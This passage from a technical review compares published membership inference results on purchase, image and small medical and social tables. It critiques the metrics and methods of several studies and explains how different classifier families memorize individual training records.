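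The baseline models followed Carlini's recipe, and the regularized models added measures against overfitting. The regularized purchase network used 50% dropout, which switches off a random half of the network's units at each training step, and doubled weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. The regularized image networks used 10% dropout, the same doubled weight decay and stronger alterations to the training photographs. The pre-trained models, used only for images, started from a network already trained on the large ImageNet collection.

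| Model | Training records | Test accuracy | Loss ratio | Online LiRA, TPR at 0.1% FPR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100, baseline | about 98,700 | 94.9% | 1.70 | 4.5% | 70.2% |
| Purchase-100, regularized | about 98,700 | 93.2% | 1.22 | 0.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, baseline | about 25,000 | 93.6% | 71.0 | 10.3% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10, regularized | about 25,000 | 94.1% | 1.88 | 2.7% | 65.8% |
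| CIFAR-10, pre-trained | about 25,000 | 97.0% | 1.36 | 0.5% | 56.6% |
| CIFAR-100, baseline | about 25,000 | 69.3% | 10.16 | 15.8% | 88.3% |
| CIFAR-100, regularized | about 25,000 | 68.2% | 1.50 | 3.1% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100, pre-trained | about 25,000 | 83.6% | 1.84 | 2.4% | 67.8% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB), baseline | up to about 25,900 | 98.7% | 1.37 | 0.3% | 53.1% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB), pre-trained | up to about 25,900 | 98.9% | 1.01 | 0.1% | 51.7% |

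Among the baselines, the purchase model leaked less than either CIFAR model and more than the traffic-sign model, which hardly leaked. Regularization cut the purchase model's leakage score by a factor of 5.4 and lowered its accuracy by 1.7 points. On CIFAR-10, it cut the score by a factor of 3.8 and raised accuracy slightly. Jebreel and Sánchez changed dropout and weight decay together on the purchase table, so their results don't show which had more effect.

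The most closely matched table and image models in the four papers are the baseline purchase model and the regularized CIFAR-10 model. Their test accuracies are 94.9% and 94.1%, their generalization gaps 4.8 and 4.7 points, and their loss ratios 1.70 and 1.88. The purchase model leaked more to LiRA, which identified 4.5% of the shoppers and 2.7% of the photographs, even though it used one query per shopper and 18 per photograph.

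It also had 100 classes instead of 10, and about 990 training records per class instead of 2,500. By the square-root rule, the difference in class size alone would make the advantage about 1.6 times as large, and the measured advantage was about 1.7 times as large. The rule may not hold for networks like these, but if it does, little of the difference has to come from the yes/no format.

### The loss ratio

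The loss ratio in the table is the model's average loss on new records divided by its average loss on its training records:

loss ratio = average test loss / average training loss

When the ratio of test loss to training loss is 1, the model has the same average loss on non-members as on members. The baseline purchase model had a test loss of 0.186 and a training loss of 0.110, a ratio of 1.7. The baseline CIFAR-10 model had a test loss of 0.227, not much higher, but a training loss of 0.0032, a ratio of 71. Its training and test accuracy differed by only about 6 points, so accuracy alone would not have shown how much lower its loss was on members.

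Jebreel and Sánchez propose the ratio as a quick warning sign that doesn't require running an attack. Across 41 models, they report a clear trend of more members being caught at higher ratios, and models with a ratio below 2 were much less vulnerable. Carlini and colleagues had already shown that the generalization gap can be a poor warning sign, since some of their CIFAR-10 models with identical gaps differed a hundredfold in how many members LiRA caught.

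The ratio works less well for comparing datasets. The baseline purchase model had a lower ratio than the regularized CIFAR-10 model but leaked more. The regularized purchase model had a ratio of 1.22 but leaked three times as much as the baseline traffic-sign model, whose ratio was 1.37. A low ratio can also mean that a model has learned very little. One CIFAR-10 network with extreme weight decay had a ratio of 1.00 and a test accuracy of 18.9%.

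The two teams also reached different conclusions about whether accuracy and privacy conflict. In Carlini's tests, more accurate CIFAR-10 models leaked more, while Jebreel and Sánchez found that pre-trained image models were both the most accurate and among the safest. The findings are compatible because Carlini's team varied the size and training of networks trained from scratch, and larger networks can both classify and memorize better. Neither team tested a pre-trained network on the purchase table.

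### An attacker who sets the threshold

In Jebreel and Sánchez's test, the attacker set the threshold using shadow models, aiming for a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.001%. Against the baseline purchase model, the attack identified about 0.52% of members, roughly 510 of 98,700 shoppers, with about one false positive. Its average precision was 98.8% if 10% of candidates were members and 89.9% if 1% were.

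Against the regularized model, the attack identified about 0.019% of members, or 19 shoppers. Average precision fell to 81.1% at a prior of 10% and 57.7% at a prior of 1%. Both figures are lower than for the regularized models on CIFAR-10 (90.9% and 66.5%) and CIFAR-100 (93.7% and 70.4%). Compared with the baseline traffic-sign model, precision was higher at a prior of 10% (81.1% against 71.8%) but slightly lower at 1% (57.7% against 59.1%).

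The average precisions at low priors overstate the attack's precision. They are taken over 256 target models, and any model on which the attack flagged members and no non-members counts as 100% precision at every prior. Calculated from the average true-positive and false-positive rates instead, precision against the regularized purchase model at a prior of 1% is about 16%, or between 11% and 28% allowing for rounding. At that prior, an attacker who targeted all 256 models would find that most of the people flagged were not members.

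The threshold carried over better on purchases than on photographs. Attacks on the regularized purchase models had an average FPR of 0.001%, as intended, with little variation. On the regularized CIFAR-10 models, the FPR was far above the same target. A likely reason is that each purchase shadow model has about 98,700 non-members, four times as many as for CIFAR-10, so the attacker can estimate the extreme end of the scores more reliably.

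Retraining also changes which records look exposed. Jebreel and Sánchez repeated the whole attack on regularized CIFAR-10 models 12 times, changing only the random choices in training. At an FPR of 0.001%, it flagged 4,833 images at least once but only 367 in all 12 runs. Ranking images by their typical likelihood ratio was steadier, with two runs agreeing on an average of 330 of the 500 images they ranked as most exposed. They did not repeat this on the purchase table, so it is unknown whether the attack would flag the same 510 shoppers each time.

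### One name, several experiments

Papers refer to all of the following as results on Purchase-100:

| Team | Training records | Target model | Test accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shokri and colleagues | 10,000 | Google's service | 65.9% | 93.5% precision |
| Shokri and colleagues | 10,000 | network with one hidden layer | 66% | 87% precision |
| Carlini and colleagues | about 98,700 | not described | not reported | 4.1% TPR at 0.1% FPR |
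| Jebreel and Sánchez, baseline | about 98,700 | fully connected network | 94.9% | 4.5% TPR at 0.1% FPR |
| Jebreel and Sánchez, regularized | about 98,700 | same, with dropout | 93.2% | 0.8% TPR at 0.1% FPR |

Precision and TPR measure different things, but a rough conversion is possible. The attack on Shokri's one-layer network caught practically every member with 87% precision, so it also flagged about 15% of non-members. An attack that catches every member at that FPR has an AUC of at least 85%. LiRA, a stronger attack, reached an AUC of only 70% on Jebreel and Sánchez's baseline model.

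Either the extra data or the better training could have made the later network safer, and none of these papers compares the same network trained on 10,000 and on 98,700 shoppers. The 2016 precision is for an attack on a model that misclassified a third of new shoppers, so it is poor evidence of how much purchase data leaks today.

### What the four papers did not hold constant

None of these four papers isolates the effect of yes/no features. Whenever a team moved from a table to photographs, it also changed the network, and usually the number of classes, the records per class, the use of altered training copies and the number of queries. Attack results differ more between the purchase and hospital tables, which share a format, than between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The evidence about labels suggests a cause that could occur in any kind of data.

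A team could separate the effect of the number of classes from the effect of class size by using more of the purchase table. Its nearly 200,000 rows are enough to give most of the 100 classes several hundred records each, and a two-class version could then use the same number per class.

A direct test of the data type would keep the shoppers, the classes and the network fixed and change only the values in the columns. The original Kaggle file records quantities, so researchers could train one model on how many of each product a shopper bought and another only on whether she bought any. They could run the reverse test on photographs by reducing every pixel to black or white while keeping the labels. Neither test needs unusual resources, since Jebreel and Sánchez trained 256 CIFAR-10 shadow models in about 29 hours on a single desktop graphics card.

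## Everyday tables and records that stand out

In January 2026, Pêra and colleagues ran the standard attacks on nine tables, most of them much smaller and simpler than the purchase and hospital tables. They found that most attacks did little better than guessing, but reported that even weak ones caught a large share of the people whose records were unique. Both findings depend heavily on how the team measured them.

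### Nine tables, six models, six attacks

The nine tables range from 318 rows to 48,446. Seven cover income, liver disease, gallstones, Covid-19 outcomes, school results, university dropout and lifestyle. The other two are the location table and a cut-down Purchase-20. For each table, the team set aside half the rows for the attacker. They trained the target models on three quarters of the other half, kept the remaining quarter as non-members, and matched these with an equal number of members. For the gallstone table, they had 119 patients to train on, and 40 members and 40 non-members to test.

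They trained six types of model on each table: naive Bayes, logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost (which adds up many small decision trees) and a small neural network. They ran six attacks on each model. Two were versions of the shadow-model classifier, one using only the predicted label and the other using the highest confidences. Each used a single shadow model. The other four were the online and offline versions of LiRA and RMIA. The online attacks used 256 shadow models and the offline ones 128, except on the three largest tables, where the numbers were 64 and 32.

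The table below gives online LiRA's results, averaged over the six model types. The last column shows the AUC of the gap attack, which flags every correctly classified record as a training member. It is calculated here from the paper's training and test accuracies, since the AUC of a yes-or-no rule equals its balanced accuracy.

| Table | Rows | Features | Classes | Online LiRA, AUC | Online LiRA, TPR at 1% FPR | Gap attack, AUC |
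|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 29,096 | 13 | 2 | 50.9% | 1.3% | 50.4% |
| Cirrhosis | 417 | 17 | 3 | 58.7% | 4.8% | 59.2% |
| Covid | 2,671 | 29 | 3 | 48.2% | 1.4% | 56.5% |
| Dropout Success | 4,423 | 36 | 3 | 59.1% | 2.4% | 55.2% |
| Gallstone | 318 | 38 | 2 | 51.6% | 2.9% | 58.5% |
| Half Million (lifestyle) | 15,855 | 28 | 12 | 54.2% | 1.2% | 56.6% |
| Locations | 5,010 | 446 | 30 | 58.3% | 2.5% | 68.8% |
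| Purchases-20 | 48,446 | 600 | 20 | 53.2% | 1.2% | 56.7% |
| Student Performance | 648 | 30 | 3 | 50.0% | 1.4% | 64.8% |

### Why the averages are so low

Some earlier attacks on the same kind of data scored far higher. Offline LiRA reached an AUC of 83.9% on the location table in tests by He and colleagues, compared with an average of 58.3% for online LiRA here. In *Demystifying Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning as a Service*, Truex, Liu and colleagues (2018) attacked decision trees trained on their own version of Purchases-20 and were right 89% of the time.

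The choice of tasks accounts for some of the difference. Six of the nine tables have only two or three classes, and the 2016 attack also barely beat guessing on its two-class tasks.

Averaging over six types of model lowers the scores further, because some types memorize very little. Pêra and colleagues limited their decision trees to ten levels, so a tree could sort the roughly 18,000 training shoppers into at most 1,024 groups. The tree classified only 52% of those shoppers correctly. By default, the software that Truex and colleagues used lets a tree keep splitting until it fits its training records. If they kept that setting, their trees would have memorized far more.

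The attacks also performed poorly. The gap attack needs no shadow models, yet it has a higher AUC than online LiRA on seven of the nine tables. The clearest case is the random forest trained on the location table, which classified 97.9% of its training records correctly but only 52.6% of new ones. The gap attack would have an AUC of about 73% against this model, while online LiRA's was 50.7%. Pêra and colleagues cite this case as evidence that overfitting does not translate directly into vulnerability. A simpler reading is that LiRA missed a leak that the gap attack would have found. LiRA assumes that confidences follow a bell curve on the logit scale, but tree models can give confidences of exactly 0 or 1, for which the logit is infinite.

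Some of the shadow-model classifiers seem to have learned the wrong pattern. On the location table, the version that uses confidences had an average AUC of 38.5%. With more than 600 members and as many non-members, a useless attack's AUC would rarely be more than 3 or 4 points from 50% by chance. Reversing the scores would give an AUC of 61.5%.

The team also found that the same attack on XGBoost models had a median accuracy close to 70% but a much lower AUC, and concluded that accuracy overstates the attack's success. But they tested equal numbers of members and non-members, so 70% accuracy reflects a real difference between the two groups.

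Pêra and colleagues suggest that tables are hard to attack because their columns are of many different types, whereas pixels are all of one type. This may explain the results on hospital and school records, but it can't explain the low scores on the location and purchase tables, where every column holds yes/no values.

The smallest tables are also too small to give reliable scores. With 40 members and 40 non-members, chance alone typically moves the AUC of a useless attack by 6 or 7 points, and an FPR of 1% allows no false positives. The gallstone score of 51.6% could therefore reflect no leakage or a fair amount. Pêra and colleagues warn that weak attacks can create a false sense of privacy, and their averages are better evidence of how well these attacks work than of how much the tables leak.

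### Do unique records leak more?

To find people whose exposure a low average might hide, Pêra and colleagues looked at single-outs, whose combination of identifying attributes occurs only once. They did this for the three tables where they thought it was clear which attributes an outsider could use to identify someone:

- In the Covid table, they used age, gender, days in hospital and the date of the first positive test, which gave 330 single-outs.
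- In the student dropout table, they used gender, nationality, special educational needs, international status and whether the student attended by day or in the evening. Only 8 students were unique.
- In the lifestyle table, they used age, gender, state and country, which gave 1,856 single-outs.

They then counted how many of the single-outs each attack labelled as members, using only XGBoost models trained without defences.

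| Attack | Covid (330) | Dropout Success (8) | Half Million (1,856) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow-model classifier, predicted label | 99.7% | 62.5% | 74.3% |
| Shadow-model classifier, confidences | 76.7% | 62.5% | 57.8% |
| Online LiRA | 52.4% | 87.5% | 68.6% |
| Offline LiRA | 62.4% | 62.5% | 58.1% |
| Online RMIA | 43.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Offline RMIA | 60.9% | 100% | 99.7% |

The figures do not support the team's conclusion that XGBoost is clearly vulnerable on single-outs, because every single-out in the test was a member. An attack that labelled everyone a member would score 100% in each column, and the paper does not give the number of unique non-members that each attack wrongly flagged.

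Such a score can be misleading. The gap attack flags every record the model classifies correctly. The XGBoost model classified 99.7% of its training records in the Covid table correctly, so the attack would catch about 99.7% of members. It would also wrongly flag 69% of new patients, because the model classified them correctly too.

The shadow-model classifier that uses the predicted label caught 99.7% of the Covid single-outs, but its average AUC on that table was 48.1%. The paper does not give the AUC for XGBoost alone. However, the six models' scores had a standard deviation of only 3.7 points, so none of them can have exceeded about 56%. Every member the attack flags scores higher than every non-member it does not flag, so its AUC is at least its TPR multiplied by the share of non-members it does not flag. An attack that catches nearly all members with an AUC of 56% must therefore wrongly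 flag at least 43% of non-members. If one candidate in ten were a member, at most about one flag in five would be right. By the same reasoning, online RMIA, which caught every single-out in the lifestyle table, must have flagged at least 37% of the non-members there.

Ordinary records are also nearly absent from the comparison. The Covid test included about 334 members, and 330 of them were single-outs. (The paper also describes the members as 25% of the training set, but that would be 250 people, fewer than the 330 single-outs.) In the lifestyle table, 1,856 of about 1,982 members were unique. For these two tables, the share of single-outs caught is almost the same as the share of all members caught, so it can't be used to judge whether unique records are easier to catch.

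Only the student table has enough ordinary records for a comparison, but it has just eight single-outs. An attack that flagged students by coin toss would catch at least five of the eight (62.5%) more than a third of the time.

A fair test would compare the share of records an attack flags as members in four groups: unique members, unique non-members, ordinary members and ordinary non-members. Suppose an attack flags 70% of unique members and 68% of unique non-members, but 55% of ordinary members and 50% of ordinary non-members. It catches more of the unique members, but it distinguishes members from non-members better among ordinary records, where the gap is 5 points rather than 2.

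An evaluator can also score each record separately. This involves training many models with a given record and many without it, then measuring how often a model from the first group gives the record a higher score than one from the second. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) reports AUCs for individual records in a table on maternal health. Sorting such AUCs by whether each record is unique would show directly whether unique records leak more.

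There is better evidence that unusual records are easier to attack. *An Understanding of the Vulnerability of Datasets to Disparate Membership Inference Attacks*, a 2022 study, summarizes an experiment in which Long and colleagues used shadow models to estimate how many neighbours each record had, meaning other records the models treated similarly. By attacking only records with few neighbours, they raised precision on handwritten digits from 51.7% to 95.05%, which they could not have achieved by flagging every record as a member.

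Having few neighbours and being a single-out are different properties of a record. Pêra and colleagues used only five of the dropout table's 36 features to decide which students were unique. Many of the students they counted as ordinary probably have a unique row across all 36 features, and the model uses all of them. Conversely, a patient with a rare combination of age and test date may have quite typical symptoms. Uniqueness on a few attributes determines how easily an outsider could connect a row with a person, which is separate from how much the model's answers change when it trains on that row.

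What an attacker learns by correctly identifying someone as a member depends on the other members who match the same description. Suppose she knows a man's age, gender and test date and wants to find out whether he died. If two members fit, and one died and the other recovered, knowing that he is a member does not tell her which outcome was his. If he is the only member who fits (a single-out), that ambiguity disappears, but according to Jebreel and colleagues, he still has plausible deniability if the table is only a sample.

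### Properties that predict leakage

Pêra and colleagues' nine tables suggest no simple way for owners to tell from a table whether a model trained on it would leak, so that they could take precautions before training. The three tables with the highest LiRA averages have 3, 3 and 30 classes, and the two with only yes/no columns rank third and fifth.

Truex and colleagues compared seven datasets using decision trees, measuring how much each feature varies among records with the same label. They reasoned that a record much like the others with its label barely changes the model's decision boundary, while an unusual one can shift it.

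| Dataset | Spread within classes | Classes | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.143 | 2 | 59.9% |
| MNIST | 0.159 | 10 | 61.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.230 | 10 | 90.4% |
| Purchases-10 | 0.382 | 10 | 82.3% |
| Purchases-20 | 0.387 | 20 | 89.0% |
| Purchases-50 | 0.387 | 50 | 93.7% |
| Purchases-100 | 0.383 | 100 | 95.7% |

The four purchase tables have almost the same spread, but attack accuracy rises from 82% to 96% as the number of classes grows. CIFAR-10 has the same number of classes as Purchases-10 and much less spread, yet the attack did better on it. The team concluded that neither spread nor the number of classes dominates.

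Yes/no columns also inflate the measure of spread. Among columns with values from 0 to 1 and the same average, the standard deviation is largest when every value is 0 or 1. If 18% of the shoppers in a class bought a product, the standard deviation of that column is √(0.18 × 0.82), or about 0.38, the figure for the purchase tables. A pixel with an average brightness of 0.18 would vary that much only if it were always either black or fully bright. The difference in spread between shoppers and photographs therefore partly reflects the format of the columns.

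*An Understanding of the Vulnerability of Datasets to Disparate Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) covers many more tables. It treats each class in 105 datasets as a separate yes/no problem, which gives 877 cases. It attacks every case with 13 combinations of target, shadow and attack models and calls a case vulnerable if the average attack accuracy is above 62%. It then narrows 118 candidate properties to seven that help separate vulnerable cases from secure ones. A classifier using those seven sorted 84.5% of the held-out cases correctly.

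Five of the seven properties describe distances between records with the same label, which were larger and more uneven in vulnerable cases. The other two are the number of columns per record and the share of yes/no features, which was higher in vulnerable cases. The authors concluded that continuous features are safer because a yes/no feature can take only two values and so has little entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a value is.

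This conclusion about yes/no features is weak. Every class in a table has the same share of yes/no features, so a table with 50 classes contributes 50 cases with an identical value, and the effective sample size is closer to 105 than to 877. The explanation also conflicts with the theory of discrete data, in which fewer possible values mean more identical rows and therefore more protection. Tables of yes/no features may leak for some other reason, such as having many columns.

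The distance measures have a similar problem. They add up the differences between two records across all columns, so tables with more columns tend to have larger distances. The distances also appear to have been measured before the columns were put on a common scale. If so, recording patients' weight in grams instead of kilograms would make the same table look more vulnerable.

A third approach estimates risk from the trained model. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) predicts LiRA's TPR from the share of non-members that a simple loss threshold correctly rules out. A line fitted to image classifiers also worked for neural networks trained on census, Texas hospital and purchase records, but it moderately overestimated the risk for text and tables. The paper recommends adjusting the line once for each type of task. Because the method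 requires the trained model's losses, it is more useful for checking a finished model than for deciding whether to train one.

The owner of a table can compare datasets to see whether the table resembles ones that leaked. This comparison can't identify which property caused the leak, because real tables differ in many ways. A rare class, for example, has a higher ratio of columns to records because it has fewer records. Identifying the cause requires changing one property while holding the others fixed.

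The 2022 study tried changing its tables. The best method combined the columns into fewer ones and added artificial records to balance the classes. It made 19% of the cases more secure and 1% more vulnerable, but lowered attack accuracy by only 2 percentage points on average. The study did not test the effect of changing the share of yes/no features.

### Small groups within a table

To test the effect of class size, Truex, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of Differential Privacy and Data Skewness on Membership Inference Vulnerability*, cut the automobile photographs in CIFAR-10 to 1% of the data, then added them back until they made up the usual 10%. At 10%, when the classes were balanced, the membership inference attack was less accurate on automobiles than on the average photograph. When automobiles made up 5% or less, it was more accurate on them, and the difference grew as they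 became rarer. Since only the number of automobiles changed, this is good evidence that being in a small class raises the risk of membership inference. It also fits Tobaben and colleagues' finding that leakage falls as the number of examples per class grows.

The team saw the same tendency in the Adult dataset, where fewer than a quarter of people earn more than $50,000. As the decision tree grew deeper and overfit more, the attack became more accurate on these high earners than on the dataset as a whole, so an average over both income groups would have understated the risk to them.

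They also attacked a model trained on photographs of faces. The attack was right about 62.8% of images of white people and 89.9% of images of people from racial minorities. It was right about 68.2% of images of men and 76.9% of images of women, who made up less than a quarter of the training images. This is weaker evidence than the automobile test, because the groups may differ in more than size. For example, one group's photographs may be more varied or harder for the model to classify.

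*Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks* (Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) examines such differences between groups in general. Trying to reduce them by making a model equally accurate for every group can increase a disadvantaged group's privacy risk. According to the 2022 study of 105 datasets, Chang and colleagues found that this happens because forcing the model to fit that group as well as the others makes it memorize the group's records.

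### When the attacker's data come from somewhere else

Most experiments give the attacker data from the same source as the target's training data. A real attacker might have records from another hospital, where patients are older or doctors record things differently. van Dartel, Damie and Hahn (2025) found in *Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in heterogeneous-data setups* that two ways of simulating this situation give opposite results.

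One study used a table of 900 heart patients from four hospitals in the United States, Switzerland and Hungary. The target model was trained on records from one hospital, and the attacker had records from another. When the non-members came from the target's own hospital, the attack was right 47.75% of the time, no better than guessing. When they came from a third hospital, it was right 91.23% of the time. An earlier study by Humphries and colleagues, which reported accuracies of up to 90%, also took its non-members from a third source.

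In the second set-up, the attacker only has to tell which patients resemble those at the target's hospital, without recognizing individuals. An attacker who did this perfectly would flag every patient from that hospital, including those the model had never seen. Van Dartel and colleagues suggest calling this a "distribution membership" attack.

They also mixed the two kinds of non-members. When 25%, 50% and 75% of the non-members came from a third hospital, accuracy was 60.7%, 57.8% and 70.2%. Accuracy did not rise steadily, perhaps because the table is so small, but the results show how much the choice of non-members can affect a score.

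The first set-up is usually the relevant one for an insurer who wants to know whether a particular woman was a patient at a hospital. The insurer mostly has to tell her apart from other people in the same area, who resemble the hospital's patients. The second set-up might matter if the insurer had a national list without addresses, but even then a flag would mostly mean that she resembles those patients.

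Taking the attacker's data from a different source did not always change the attack's accuracy much. On a table of about 650 students from two Portuguese schools, the attack was right 50.3% of the time when the attacker's data came from the other school and 57.1% when it came from a random mix of both. On the heart table, the random mix gave 51.6%, so the attack barely worked even with well-matched data. Neither result shows how much accuracy a strong attack would lose if its data came from a different source.

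The 2019 study of skewed data also tested attackers whose copies of the data contain errors, by adding random noise to the shadow models' training data. At the highest noise level, this cut attack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 67.5% to 56.6%, but accuracy on Purchases-20 barely changed (80.7% against 80.4%). Adding the noise to the record under attack lowered accuracy on Purchases-20 much more, to 56.0%.

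The experiment did not test an attacker with poor information about shoppers, who would have some of the products wrong. The noise was always a positive number between 0 and some maximum, which was never more than 1. A 0 in the shadow data therefore became a value between 0 and 1, and a 1 became a value between 1 and 2, so the noisy values still showed which products each shopper had bought. The results therefore don't establish that an attacker needs only a rough idea of what shoppers buy.

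## How the choice of classifier changes the risk

The owner of a table often cannot change its records but can choose what kind of model to train on them. Several teams have attacked different kinds of model trained on the same table, with accuracy ranging from no better than guessing to over 90%, depending on the model.

### Four models of the same shoppers

Shokri and colleagues trained four models on the same 10,000 records from Purchase-100. They trained one with Google's machine-learning service, which offered no settings, and two with Amazon's. One Amazon model used the default settings, with 10 passes over the training data and a very small penalty on large weights. The other used 100 passes and a penalty 100 times as large. The fourth model was the team's own neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units.

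The last column below gives the median precision of the shadow-model attack across the 100 classes, at a prior of 50%. The gap attack's precision is calculated from the two accuracies.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap attack precision | Shadow-model attack precision (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 99.9% | 65.6% | 60.4% | 94% |
| Amazon, 10 passes | 94.1% | 46.8% | 66.8% | 74% |
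| Amazon, 100 passes | 100% | 50.4% | 66.5% | 84% |
| Local network | 83.0% | 67.0% | 55.3% | plotted only; below Google's |

Google's model leaked the most, although its generalization gap (34 percentage points) was smaller than those of the two Amazon models (47 and 50). The team concluded that more overfitting means more leakage only among models of the same type. Of the two Amazon models, the one with the larger gap did leak more.

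The generalization gap depends only on whether predictions are correct, while the shadow-model attack also uses the model's confidences. A model might classify two shoppers correctly, but with 99% confidence for the one it trained on and 60% for the other. The shadow-model attack can use that difference to distinguish them, which the gap attack cannot do. Google's confidences must have revealed much more about membership than Amazon's, because the shadow-model attack's precision was 34 points above the gap attack's on Google's model and only 7 points above it on Amazon's default model.

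This single comparison on one table shows that the choice of model can matter more than the size of the gap. It does not show which type of model to avoid, because neither company disclosed what type it had trained. If 1% of the shoppers tested were members, instead of 50%, only about 14% of those flagged on Google's model would be members.

### How each kind of model memorizes a row

A **decision tree** sorts each record into a leaf through a series of tests, such as whether a shopper bought milk. Its confidence in a class is that class's share of the training records in the leaf. Suppose a patient shares a leaf with 19 others, and 12 of the 20, including her, had the same procedure. The tree predicts that procedure with 60% confidence. Without her record, the confidence would be 11 out of 19, or 58%, if the rest of the tree stayed the same. If the tree keeps splitting until she is alone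 in a leaf, it predicts her procedure with 100% confidence. Without her record, it might predict a different one.

A **random forest** averages the predictions of many trees. Each tree usually trains on records drawn at random with replacement, which leaves out about 37% of the table. If the trees grow fully, nearly all of the 63% that trained on a patient's record predict her actual procedure. If 30% of the other trees also predict it, the forest's confidence is about 0.63 + 0.37 × 0.3, or 74%. For a patient with the same details who was not in the training data, it would be about 30%.

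**Boosting** builds trees one after another, fitting each to the errors of the earlier ones. Records that the model still gets wrong have the most influence on the next tree, so over hundreds of rounds the model can correct its predictions for even very unusual ones. XGBoost, a boosting program, has a setting called the minimum child weight that stops leaves from becoming too small. In a two-class model, a record with current predicted probability p counts for p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. A minimum weight of 1 therefore requires at least four records in a leaf, and a minimum of 8 requires at least 32. No single tree can then put a patient in a leaf of her own, but she falls into a different small group in each tree, and the combination of groups may be unique to her.

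**Neural networks** can fit records exactly if they have enough weights and train for long enough. The local network in the cloud comparison had about 90,000 weights for 10,000 shoppers.

**Logistic regression** has one weight for each combination of feature and class. On a narrow table such as Adult, about 10,000 people share a small number of weights, so no individual has much influence on them. Purchase-100 requires 60,000 weights, or six per shopper, which is enough to fit every shopper. Pêra and colleagues found that their logistic regression correctly classified every training record in the location table, Purchases-20 and the gallstone table, which has 38 features for 119 training patients.

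**Naive Bayes** stores about as many numbers as logistic regression, but each is a summary of one column within one class, such as the share of shoppers in the class who bought milk. In a class of 100, one shopper changes that share by at most about one percentage point. The method treats the columns as independent, so it cannot learn that one person bought an unusual combination of products.

A **k-nearest-neighbours** classifier keeps the training records and classifies a new record by a vote among the k closest ones. With k = 5, a member's own record is normally the nearest neighbour, so her class gets at least one of the five votes, while a non-member's class may get none.

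### Scores by family

Truex and colleagues ran the shadow-model attack on four of these families, using 10,000 randomly chosen records from each dataset. The table gives the attack's accuracy for four of their seven datasets.

| Dataset | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Nearest neighbours | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 59.9% | 50.2% | 51.2% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.4% | 67.4% | 68.3% | 50.0% |
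| Purchases-10 | 82.3% | 66.8% | 53.8% | 51.0% |
| Purchases-100 | 95.7% | 90.2% | 62.2% | 57.6% |

Decision trees leaked most on all seven datasets, and naive Bayes leaked least on nearly all of them. Truex and colleagues attribute this to how much one record can change each model. A new record with an unusual combination of features can add a branch to a decision tree, but it only slightly shifts the averages in naive Bayes. Their paper also lists neural networks, but those figures come from the 2016 experiments, most of them on Google's models of unknown type, so they do not belong in the ranking.

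The attack's scores on decision trees may mostly reflect the trees' poor predictions on new records. Together, its precision and accuracy imply that it caught practically every member on all seven datasets. It also wrongly flagged about 80% of non-members on Adult, 19% on CIFAR-10 and 8% on Purchases-100. The gap attack, which labels a record a member if the model classifies it correctly, would produce the same pattern on trees that get every training record right and 80%, 19% and 8% of new ones. That is plausible for fully grown trees, which output a confidence of 0 or 1 almost everywhere, so an attacker can use only whether the prediction is correct. Truex and colleagues do not report the trees' accuracy, but under this explanation the Purchases-100 tree would misclassify 92% of new shoppers, making it useless to a retailer.

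Naive Bayes did well against an attacker who saw only the model's answers. An attacker who obtained the averages stored in the model might do much better. According to Murakonda and colleagues' formula for published frequencies, 600 frequencies computed from a class of 100 shoppers would put the scores of members and non-members about √6, or 2.4, standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUC of about 96%. The real AUC would be lower because purchases are correlated, but a retailer that hands over the model itself should not rely on the 57.6% in the table.

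Pêra and colleagues compared six classifier families on their nine mostly small tables. Random forests, XGBoost and decision trees were the most exposed to LiRA and RMIA, and the first two had median attack AUCs above 55%. Naive Bayes, logistic regression and a small neural network were the most robust. The three most exposed families also had the largest generalization gaps. Averaged over the nine tables, the gap was 27 points for XGBoost, 22 for random forests, 20 for decision trees, 14 for the network, 12 for logistic regression and 7 for naive Bayes.

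XGBoost, logistic regression and the network each had an average test accuracy of around 72%, so an owner could have avoided the most overfitted of the three without losing accuracy. The case against trees was stronger on Purchases-20, where the network classified 90.9% of new shoppers correctly, logistic regression 88.3%, XGBoost 83.6%, the random forest 61.1% and the single tree 39.2%. A shopper's class depends on her whole basket, but a tree with ten levels uses at most ten of the 600 products to classify her.

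LiRA barely beat guessing against the random forest trained on the location table, even though the model's training accuracy was 45 points higher than its test accuracy. The gap attack would have done much better. Pêra and colleagues also tried four simple attacks that need no shadow models, based on correctness, confidence, loss and entropy. These did slightly better than the shadow-model attacks, especially against XGBoost.

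RMIA may identify more training members than LiRA does when the target is a boosted-tree model. Zarifzadeh and colleagues attacked boosted trees as well as neural networks, and when they allowed no false positives, RMIA caught about ten times as many members as the other attacks. Pêra and colleagues found little difference between the two attacks, with LiRA slightly ahead. The averages Pêra and colleagues report for XGBoost could therefore understate its leakage, but the two studies differ too much to be sure.

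The two comparisons by family also differ on logistic regression, which leaked heavily on Truex's purchase tables but was among the most robust models in Pêra and colleagues' tests. The difference probably comes from the shape of the tables. Six of Pêra's nine tables have only two or three classes, and on most of those logistic regression had too few weights to fit every record. On the location table, which has 446 columns and 30 classes, its gap was 45 points, as large as the random forest's. Simple models are therefore safer only for tables with few columns and classes relative to the number of records.

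### Depth, leaf size and number of trees

The risk can vary as much within a family of classifiers as between families. Preen and Smith (2025), in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, tested more than 73,000 combinations of table, tree method and settings. They used six two-class tables, including records of liver patients, heart-failure patients and emergency-department visits. For each combination they split the table at random ten times, ran LiRA with 100 shadow models, and averaged the results.

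They found that settings that were risky on one table were usually risky on the others. They measured this agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. It averaged 0.64 for decision trees, 0.72 for random forests and 0.67 for XGBoost between pairs of tables.

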